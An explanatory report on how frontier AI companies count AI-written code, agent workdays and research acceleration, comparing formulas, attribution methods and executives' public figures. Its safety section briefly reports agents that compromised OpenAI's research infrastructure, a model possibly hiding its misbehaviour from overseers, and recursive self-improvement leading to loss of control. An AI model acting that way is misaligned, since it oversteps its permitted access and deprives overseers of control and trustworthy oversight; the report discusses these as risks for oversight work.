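# AI-Written Code and AI-Run Experiments Inside Frontier AI Companies: What the Published Figures Show

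## Why AI-written code is counted, and the terms needed to follow the figures

AI-written code is program code that an AI model produces on a person's instruction. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. They now use their own models to write much of the software for the next ones. They also publish figures on what fraction of their code AI writes, how many AI agents they run, and how much research those agents carry out. Many people use these figures to judge how far AI has begun to build itself. Whether the figures can show this depends on what building a model involves and how much of that work is coding.

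### The six phases of making a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. In training, computers run vast amounts of text through the network, later set it tasks and score its answers, and after each step adjust the values slightly to improve the results. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Companies have to ration this processing power, which the industry calls compute. Between large runs, researchers spend much of their time looking for changes that will make the next run produce a better model.

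Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks in a job. The standard American list, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists includes tasks as broad as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". The research group Epoch AI therefore wrote a more detailed list for AI research and development (R&D). Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

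Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone first has to decide whether the idea deserves people and chips. If it does, the team designs a test by choosing which mixes to try, how small a model to use, and what result would count as success. To build the test, the team prepares the text and writes the code that feeds it to the model. It then runs the experiment by training several small models and watching for faults, while other staff keep the chips working. (Epoch AI also counts keeping finished models available to customers as part of "run".) Next, the team analyzes the results, mainly to find out whether the gain is real, and communicates them to colleagues, some of whom will decide what happens next. If the idea holds up, engineers add it to the core training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which adopts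 the same six phases, describes adding ideas to the core training run as the goal of much AI research, and says that a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop.

Writing code is only part of the build phase, which also includes making datasets. Even so, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI tools arrived. The figure is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa calls it very uncertain.

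Other writers divide the process differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages and counts coding as part of designing experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses two categories. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training, while research covers choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Epoch AI presents its own list as a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research workflow. If so, a list of human tasks would miss most of what mattered.

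### Commits, agents and tokens

A company keeps its shared code in a codebase, and version-control software records every change to it. A programmer saves a set of edits as a commit, which carries an author's name and a date. According to Anthropic, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, saw roughly one billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. Before a change enters the codebase, colleagues usually read it for mistakes, which is called code review. If they approve the change, they merge it. Merged code is code the company has accepted, which excludes the many drafts and throwaway scripts that researchers write. An experiment, in this field, usually means training or testing a model under changed conditions to see what difference the change makes. It uses compute as well as working hours.

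AI entered this routine gradually. Autocomplete tools suggest the rest of a line, or the next few lines, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke. From 2023 to 2025, people asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them into their files. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, takes a single instruction and works through many steps, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their independence, since a chatbot exchange is often short and self-contained, while an agent can work alone for minutes or hours. Agents now also hand work to other agents.

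Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. A token count measures how much text models processed, but not what they achieved with it.

Counts of code are popular partly because version control already stores the lines, dates and authors. OpenAI acknowledges that such indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows exactly how they relate to research progress. Epoch AI calls the wider habit of measuring what is easy to measure "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

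### Four quantities that public debate runs together

Authorship is the simplest of the four. The AI-written share is the fraction of a stated body of code that AI wrote. Anthropic put it at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was first released in February 2025.

The AI-written share of code doesn't measure who directs the work. If a person dictated every step to an agent that typed every line, the share would be 100%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. For its own research, Anthropic rates tasks by automation level, a scale of how independently AI does the work. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its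 AI R&D work* (2026) reported the result in September. AI can therefore write most of a company's code while people still lead most of its research.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time. It can differ from the growth in code. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times the daily volume of code from 2024, a rise that the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by about four, which Anthropic suspected was also somewhat high.

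Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's overall progress in building better models. It matters most for forecasts of where AI is heading, and it is by far the hardest to observe.

Even careful journalism often confuses these quantities. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But running time is an input, and an agent can run for eight hours and produce something that its user throws away. OpenAI's figure therefore does not determine either researcher uplift or research acceleration.

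These quantities can differ widely, as they did at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Claude was writing more than four-fifths of the company's merged code. Yet in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. A system card is the technical and safety document that a company issues with a model. According to the card, as Kwa quotes it, the speed-up was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

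One limit on research acceleration is the work that AI has not sped up. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher can complete at most twice as many projects of the same kind. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

Compute also limits progress, because faster researchers have more ideas to test but the supply of chips for testing them does not grow to match. Better methods are also only one source of better models, since companies improve models by using more compute in training too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that for AI to double the pace of model improvement, researchers would have to discover better methods perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require a speed-up in their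 labour of roughly 4 to 9 times. Kwa, on different assumptions, estimates a required labour speed-up of about 3.5 times. On either estimate, researcher uplift has to be well above 2 before research acceleration reaches 2.

The gap at Anthropic has since narrowed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August the company still said Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and that research was not yet going twice as fast. That wording was firmer than the unpublished version of the same document, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In November METR published the results of a long investigation inside the company. Brinsa writes that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic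 was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Cotra adds that METR attributed most of the current pace to AI, though its reasons are not public.

So research acceleration seems to have increased a lot in about half a year. The AI-written share of code could not have reflected such a large change, because it is already above 80% and has little room to rise.

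### Why the figures matter for safety

An AI system that can research how to make models more capable can probably also research how to make them safe. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, which it says could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

There is some evidence that this can work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in alignment, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers took the gap in performance between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it was recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring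 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

The danger comes from the same ability. An AI system that could design and train its own successor without people would have reached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic fears that the occasional misaligned behaviour of present models could then compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way to that point safely. It has already had trouble at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 it found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training.

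Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation affects both. Agents write more code and make more decisions than people can check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human employees would not accept. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure, particularly if a model tries to hide its misbehaviour.

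The term "manageable range" can describe the levels of capability at which AI is useful for safety research and people can still contain its dangers. Better monitoring and security would raise its upper limit. A good measure of automation might show when a company's AI enters this range and give warning before it leaves.

Researcher uplift among safety staff would be the most useful measure for the lower edge. The upper edge would require measuring research acceleration and the direction of the work, and comparing them with the state of oversight. The AI-written share is a poor guide to either edge, though it gives some idea of how much code people have to review. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that there was little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, or on how often AI's errors get past human reviewers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding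 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that companies report how much of their R&D AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how they allocate compute.

People with access to a company's private data can still disagree about whether its models have crossed a risk threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

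The evidence includes code counts, statements by company leaders, internal usage records, task ratings, staff surveys, controlled trials and economic models. Outside assessments go deepest, but the public sees only part of them. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

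## How a share of AI-written code is calculated

To calculate the share of its code that AI wrote, a company has to choose a numerator and a denominator. The numerator might be the lines that agents wrote, those lines plus the autocomplete suggestions that programmers accepted, or every commit that involved AI. The denominator might be all merged code, only production code (the part that runs in a live product or system), or all the code anyone wrote, including scripts that ran once. The result also depends on whether the company counts characters, lines or commits.

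### Five correct answers for one team

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, in 50 commits. Agents wrote 6,000 of the lines, and programmers accepted 1,500 from autocomplete and typed the other 2,500 themselves. Of the agents' 6,000 lines, 4,000 are tests (code that checks whether other code works) and boilerplate (standard code that varies little from one program to the next). The agents also wrote 20,000 lines of unmerged scripts for jobs such as plotting one experiment's results. AI wrote at least one line in 48 of the 50 commits.

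| Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' merged lines: 6,000 | All merged lines: 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines from agents and autocomplete: 7,500 | All merged lines: 10,000 | 75% |
| All AI lines, scripts included: 27,500 | All lines, scripts included: 30,000 | 92% |
| Agents' merged lines, minus tests and boilerplate: 2,000 | Merged lines, minus the same 4,000: 6,000 | 33% |
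| Commits with some AI lines: 48 | All commits: 50 | 96% |

The commit count is the least informative of these figures. It would still be 96% if AI had written only one line in each of the 48 commits, or 48 lines out of 10,000. The 92% depends mostly on the scripts. If the agents had written 60,000 lines of them, it would rise to 96% with no change to the software the team kept. Calculating the 33% requires assuming that people wrote no tests or boilerplate. If half of their 2,500 lines were tests, leaving those out as well would raise the agents' share to 42%.

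At Anthropic, the share in the autumn of 2025 also depended on which code was counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, and that the share would be closer to 90% if every script that was at all useful were included. The estimates were based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Anthropic has since made the same distinction. Its figure of more than 80% for May 2026 covers lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that its leaders had mentioned in public includes scripts and experimental code, as the company explains in a footnote.

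AI companies also have to decide whether to count two kinds of output that ordinary software firms don't have: code that models write as exercises during their own training, and artificial data that models generate for training other models. Redwood Research excludes both and counts only the kind of work that human employees do or might otherwise have done. A company that counted the training exercises could report a share close to 100% regardless of what its engineers did.

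A company-wide average also doesn't show which teams use AI most or what kind of code it writes. Redwood Research believed that a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached about 90% while the company as a whole was near half. If a company's agents write 9,000 lines of internal web pages and its researchers write 1,000 lines of training code by hand, the AI-written share is 90%, but most of what improves the company's next model may be in the other 10%.

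### Google's formula for autocomplete

Google published an exact formula when autocomplete was still the main way for AI to write code. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share as follows:

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The share was 50% in June 2024. The formula excludes anything that programmers copy and paste, and it does not subtract accepted suggestions that they later delete.

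A newer version of the calculation also counts pasted text in the denominator, as long as the passage is under 1,000 characters and isn't a whole file. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI share over the same four weeks of March 2025 was 28.7% with pastes and 70.6% without them. From these two figures, we can work out that of every 100 characters counted with pastes included, AI supplied about 29, programmers typed about 12, and about 59 came from short pastes.

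Neither version is clearly better. Much pasted text is existing code that someone moved or reused, so the newer formula understates AI's share of newly written code. It also counts code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot as human work.

The share also depends on things that have little to do with how well the model codes. Tabachnyk and colleagues changed how the editor stored and reused suggestions so that more of them appeared in time to be useful. This change alone raised the share by 41% in relative terms. They call the share a "proxy" for productivity and measure productivity in other ways.

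Both formulas cover only completions in the editor, and neither was designed for an agent that writes whole files. It is therefore unclear how Google's later public figures were calculated. Its chief executive gave a share of 75% in April 2026, compared with 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 25% is half of what the original formula gave in 2024 and looks more like a count that includes pastes, though this is a guess from the size of the numbers. By 2026 the chief executive was describing the work as "truly agentic", so the 75% was probably counted in yet another way.

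### Crediting lines to an agent

The editor logs each autocomplete suggestion that a programmer accepts, which leaves a clear record. When agents write code, someone has to work out afterwards which merged lines came from AI.

One way to calculate the share is to count labelled commits. An agent that commits its own work can add a header naming itself, and the company counts the commits with that header. *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* describes an engineer's pilot of this method. The count gave 65%, but the engineer puts the real figure closer to 80%, because some colleagues let Claude Code write everything and then committed the work by hand out of habit. The higher figure relies on what those colleagues said when asked.

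Another way is to compare the merged code with what the AI wrote. Anthropic offers business customers a dashboard that does this for each pull request, which is a set of changes that a programmer submits for merging. When a pull request merges, the software looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then matches the lines added by the pull request against what Claude wrote in those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It leaves out blank lines, lines with only brackets, and automatically generated files. If a programmer has changed Claude's code by more than 20%, the software doesn't count it as Claude's.

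Anthropic calls these metrics deliberately conservative. That is believable for the line count, which leaves out older sessions and heavily edited code. But the dashboard also shows the percentage of pull requests "with" Claude Code, which includes any pull request with at least one line written with the tool. This method is similar to the commit count that gave 96% in the example above. The dashboard's third number, the lines that users accepted during their sessions, doesn't subtract lines they deleted afterwards. A customer could therefore choose among three quite different measures for the same month.

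Anthropic may use other rules for its own code. The company says that its internal attribution has gaps, and that the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no human wrote. Both lower the reported share and the highest value it can reach. For example, if conventional code generators produce 8% of the merged lines and the company includes those lines in the total, the share can't exceed 92%, even if people write no code.

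Published figures can also differ in what they count. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that 70–90% of code across its teams was "written with Claude Code assistance", whereas the May 2026 figure is for code "authored by Claude". Code written with assistance might include code that a person mostly wrote, so it would be a mistake to read the two figures as a trend.

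### What pushes the share up

Agents can use more lines than a person would for the same task, for instance by adding comments or handling errors that will never occur. Suppose a person could have done the work of the agents' 6,000 merged lines in 3,000. If the agents' work is counted as 3,000 lines, the team's total falls to 7,000 and the agents' share falls from 60% to 43%. The same problem affects productivity estimates based on code volume, and Kwa has to assume that a line of code at Anthropic is as good and as compact as it was before 2025.

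People also ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. According to Redwood Research, AI lets engineers produce a lot of very low-value code, which raises the AI-written share much more than it raises useful output. This is probably the largest distortion in any count that includes scripts, because a researcher who once made do with a rough chart can now have an interactive page for every experiment.

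Some of the extra work is valuable, though. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which suggests that the work would not have been done without AI. Counting lines does not distinguish those fixes from the interactive pages.

Rework can inflate the share too. If agents have to rewrite 1,000 of their own lines later in the month, the team will have merged 7,000 agent lines out of 11,000. The share rises from 60% to 64%, though the software is no bigger than before. If people do the rewriting instead, the share falls to 55%. So a company whose agents fix their own code will report a higher share than one whose engineers fix it, even if the agents made the same mistakes. Counting only the lines still in place after, say, three months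 would be one remedy.

How much rework distorts the share depends on the quality of the code. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by May 2026, though not all of them agreed. Staff also corrected Claude, or took over from it mid-task, less and less often over the year. If they are right about the quality, rework distorted the share more in 2025 than it does now. But this is largely the opinion of people assessing their own employer's product. A falling rate of corrections during a session also doesn't show whether other engineers can still build on the code a year later, which is a harder test of its quality.

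Incentives can also affect the share. Meta set formal targets for AI use, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. In late 2025, it wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Engineers can meet a target like the first by having an agent make small edits they could have typed faster themselves.

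The second target is also easy to misread. A team can meet it with AI writing just under half of its code, if all the engineers commit equal amounts and the 35% outside the target use no AI.

Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but there are softer pressures to use AI. Redwood Research notes that staff at an AI company may use its models as much as they can to learn what the models are good for and to test the product before customers do. The dashboard Anthropic offers its customers includes a leaderboard of the top ten contributors, which a manager can sort by pull requests or by lines. This doesn't prove that anyone games the count, but it does mean that a rising share partly reflects how much a company wants its staff to use AI.

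### Work that leaves few lines or none

Some of the most useful work AI does adds little or no code to the codebase. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. Switching off an option might change only one line of merged code, or none.

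In a survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase. Learning about a codebase produces no code, and an engineer who understands it better might write a shorter program or decide that no program is needed.

The share also excludes code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic before they merge. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. When the reviewer catches a bug, the faulty line is still credited to whoever wrote it. A count of added lines also excludes deletions, although removing useless code often helps other programmers.

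The same goes for most of the research loop outside the build phase. An agent might propose an experiment, monitor a training run overnight, or notice that a promising result came from a faulty test. Only the code it writes along the way can count towards the share, and that code is usually scripts, which a merged-code figure leaves out. The gap between the work AI does and the work these figures count may be widening. In the sessions that Anthropic studied over seven months, people moved towards having Claude deploy and run code, analyse data and write non-code documents, while the proportion of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half.

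So the share can overstate AI's contribution to useful code while understating its contribution to research. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Why the share stops informing near its ceiling

Even a perfect count would run into a problem of arithmetic. Take a team's output before AI as 1, all of it written by hand. Let *s* be the AI share now, and let *h* be the amount that people still write by hand, compared with before. People's lines make up 1 − *s* of the new total, so:

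total output = *h* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A 95% share is compatible with very different increases in output. If people write as much code by hand as they did before, *h* is 1 and the team produces 20 times as much code as before. If they write only a tenth as much by hand, *h* is 0.1 and the team's output has doubled.

At low shares the range is much narrower. If total output hasn't fallen and people write no more code by hand than they used to, a share of 20% means that output is between 1 and 1.25 times its earlier level. The upper limit rises to 2 at a share of 50%, 5 at 80%, and 20 at 95%. The share therefore gives a fair amount of information about the volume of code early on, when it is low, but very little later. Small errors in attribution also matter much more at high shares. If the true share is 97% and the company measures 95%, the correct upper limit is 33 instead of 20.

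Output has often grown by far less than the upper limit. Google's chief executive estimated that AI had made engineering about 10% faster when the company's share was around 30%, 9to5Google reported. A 30% share would have allowed for 43% more code. DX's *How Google is accelerating code migrations with AI* reports that AI generated 70% of the changes in one large clean-up of Google's codebase, and that the work took half as long as it previously had by hand. In the period when Anthropic's teams wrote 70–90% of their code with Claude's assistance, pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67%. These comparisons are loose because speed, time saved and pull requests don't measure lines of code, but they suggest that, up to that point, AI was largely writing code that people would otherwise have typed themselves.

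In Anthropic's later figures, by contrast, output grew more than Claude's share would allow if engineers wrote no more code themselves than before. On that assumption, a share of 80% allows for at most five times the code, but the typical engineer was merging eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026. The mismatch had grown by the autumn. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing put Claude's share above 90% in September and each engineer's daily code at more than 45 times the 2024 volume, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). A share of exactly 90% would allow for ten times the code. Taken literally, 45 times the code with a 90% share would leave each engineer responsible for about four and a half times as much non-Claude code as they wrote in total in 2024.

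Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to be typing more code than ever. Most likely, AI's true share is well above the stated minimum, or much of the remainder is auto-generated code and Claude's own work that the attribution missed. For engineers to be writing no more by hand than in 2024, AI's real share would have to be at least 87.5% in the spring and nearly 98% by the autumn. The two multiples may also measure different things, since Montoro notes that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

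If the multiples are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months, while the published share rose from "more than 80%" to "more than 90%".

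## Public statements and filings by company leaders

Most of the percentages in public debate come from executives in interviews, on podcasts or on social media, where they seldom specify which code they mean. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, collected several of these remarks from January 2026, and TechSpot gathered others that May. Anthropic has also published figures in a long report and in the filings for its stock market listing. Montoro covered the first filing in October, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered the amended one in November.

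| Date | Speaker | Figure | Code it covers | Method given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code | None | TechSpot |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | 20–30%, "written by software" | Code in Microsoft's repositories and some projects | None | TechSpot |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | None | Redwood Research |
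| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% is "absolutely true" | Code within Anthropic, then "many teams" | None | Redwood Research |
| Late 2025 | Google | 50% | New code | None | TechSpot |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "pretty much 100%" | Anthropic as a whole | None | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Anthropic as a whole | None | Nolan |
| January 2026 | "Roon", a researcher at OpenAI | 100% | Roon's own code | None | Nolan |
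| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code | None | TechSpot |
| May 2026 | Krishna Rao, finance chief of Anthropic | "90%-plus" | Anthropic's code | None | TechSpot |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, in a report | More than 80% in May | Lines merged to production | Brief footnote | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, in its prospectus | More than 90% in September | Code contributions | Internal records, with "contribution" undefined | Montoro |

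### Google, Microsoft and companies outside the frontier

The share of Google's code written by AI rose from 25% to 50% in about a year, and from 50% to 75% in roughly half that time. AI's use in coding may well have grown that quickly, though a change in how Google counts AI-written code could account for part of the rise.

Nadella's statement was less precise than some retellings of it. In TechSpot's report, his range covered code in Microsoft's repositories and in some of its projects, and "written by software" could include code from conventional generators. Nine months later, Nolan reported that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, turning the top of Nadella's hedged range into a single figure for all of Microsoft.

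Meta's 55% and 75% were targets, so they don't belong in the table.

Many companies that don't train frontier models report shares just as high. TechSpot lists Airbnb at 60%, Snap at more than 65%, and DoorDash at probably close to two-thirds. Chime, a consumer finance company, said the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped had risen from 29% to 84% in four months. TechSpot notes that some of these companies count new code, while others count shipped code or anything AI assisted with.

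Chime's 84% is about the same as the share Anthropic reported for May 2026. This doesn't mean that the two companies have automated AI research to the same degree, because a high share shows only that a company's programmers have adopted coding agents. A bank's app developers can do that as quickly as programmers at an AI company.

### Amodei's 90% prediction

The most disputed of these claims began as a forecast in March 2025, when Amodei told an interviewer that AI would probably be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Amodei added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code, though programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. Amodei didn't say whose code the forecast covered.

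The prediction failed as a forecast about programmers in general. In September 2025, reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but a study in the journal *Science* supports the same conclusion. According to Nolan, the study found in January 2026 that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub in the United States, and less elsewhere.

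The forecast may have been more accurate for some kinds of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a startup developing an AI data scientist, told The Information that he would not be surprised if AI wrote 90% of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. He was including code that AI had only drafted, and he put the share much lower for back-end code.

Redwood Research judged Amodei's forecast on its most charitable reading, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Amodei had encouraged this reading in September 2025, six months after the forecast, when he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic and that people had thought the prediction wrong only because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Redwood objects that 70% is very different from 90%. At 70%, the share of code that AI didn't write is three times as large as at 90%.

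In October, Amodei discussed the forecast with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

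Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, with only a minority of teams near 90%, and concluded that the claim was probably false as stated. It blamed Amodei more than the journalists because he had qualified the statement without clearly correcting it. It also rejected the same claim from an Anthropic employee who spoke at the Curve conference.

Redwood's 50% figure was as hard for outsiders to check as Amodei's 90%. However, Anthropic's later figures support Redwood's conclusion that the share was below 90%. Anthropic reported that Claude's share of merged code was "more than 80%" in May 2026. If the share had already passed 90%, Anthropic would presumably have said so, because its leaders were quoting that number in public. If so, the share was also below 90% in October 2025, unless it fell over the winter while use of Claude was growing fast. This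 doesn't confirm that the average was as low as 50%.

Amodei's statement could still be true if "within Anthropic" meant on some teams there, which is roughly what he told Benioff when pressed. Even "many teams" is compatible with Redwood's "minority" if the company has enough teams.

The broader sense would count every script that was at all useful. Redwood Research estimates that AI wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines. To bring the total to 90%, AI would also have had to write 400 lines of scripts for every 100 merged lines, while people wrote no scripts. Agents can produce that much throwaway code, but Amodei didn't mention scripts, and Redwood doubts that most listeners thought he was including them.

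Redwood took the forecast to imply about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, but thought nine to fifteen months was more realistic, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic reported more than 80% for the fourteenth month after the forecast and more than 90% for the eighteenth. So Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date by up to a year, while Redwood was either right or a few months early. The range is uncertain because gaps in Anthropic's attribution could have hidden when the true share passed 90%.

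After the episode, Redwood Research advised against putting much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple questions of fact. It asked Anthropic to publish the share in a formal document that states exactly what it includes. Redwood said it does believe specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check them before they appear.

### From "100%" to "more than 80%"

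Individual engineers made the next claims. In January 2026, Cherny wrote on X that Claude had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months, and that Cherny no longer made even small edits by hand. Cherny had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. Roon, who posts under a pseudonym, also claimed that AI wrote 100% of Roon's code.

These claims are fairly easy to believe, since people know whether they still type code, but they are a poor guide to anyone else's work. Cherny runs the team that makes the tool and probably uses it more than almost anyone.

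Cherny's other claim, that the figure was "pretty much 100%" across Anthropic, is harder to accept because an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70% and 90% for the company, and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. Even that range may include code written with Claude's assistance, as the identical range Anthropic gave its customers does.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei also said that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. This claim is much stronger than the one from 2025, because software engineering includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. The twelve months end in January 2027. Montoro reports that Anthropic, in its October prospectus, still described engineers who direct and review Claude's work.

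In May, Rao told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of Anthropic's code. A few weeks later, the company reported a share of more than 80% for the same month. Because the two figures overlap in time, a change in Claude's abilities can't explain the gap.

The scripts and experimental code that only the leaders' figure includes could plausibly account for the difference. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, another 100 lines of scripts, all written by Claude, would raise its total share to 90%. If it wrote 85, another 50 lines would be enough. Both amounts are far below the 400 lines that Amodei's claim would have needed in October 2025, so Rao's figure was probably correct when scripts and experimental code are counted.

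News outlets chose different figures from the report for their headlines. The Decoder used "over 90%", though its article also gave the lower figure and explained the difference. The Next Web used the measured share in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Someone who read only the headlines could have thought they described two different months. Both articles covered the original June text, which is also the version quoted here. Anthropic amended the report in September.

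Anthropic said in its October prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of "code contributions" but did not define the term, which made the figure ambiguous again. As Montoro notes, a contribution could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and Anthropic didn't say how much of the code reached production without human edits. If the figure covers merged lines, the share not credited to Claude fell from just under 20% to less than 10% in four months. If it includes scripts, Claude's share may not have changed, because Anthropic's leaders were already saying 90% in the spring.

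The term "contributions" probably excludes throwaway scripts, because the amended filing, according to Europa Press, measures the growth in code by what engineers contribute to the company's codebase.

When Anthropic's leaders gave percentages in spoken remarks in January and May, the company's more careful figures for the same periods were lower by about ten percentage points or more. Within months, though, the more careful figures reached the leaders' numbers. An executive's percentage is therefore probably best read as a description of the company's heaviest users, or of its broadest way of counting, and as a rough forecast for everyone else.

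### Eight times as much code, then 45 times

Anthropic has also published how much more code each person produces than before. It has defined this growth in three ways.

| Where | Growth | Period | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the June report (Anthropic) | 8 times | "Today" | 2021–2025 | Code that engineers ship per quarter, on average |
| Main text of the June report (Anthropic) | 8 times | April to June 2026 | 2024 | Code that the typical engineer merges per day |
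| Prospectus and its amendment (Montoro, Europa Press) | More than 45 times | July to September 2026 | 2024 | Average daily code contributed per engineer |

The two versions in the June report can't both be exact. Anthropic says that lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. A baseline of 2024 alone is therefore the same as Kwa's baseline of 2021 to 2024, but including 2025 raises it. If engineers merged twice as many lines in 2025 as before, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The main text's version is the better one to use because it is more specific and matches the company's chart.

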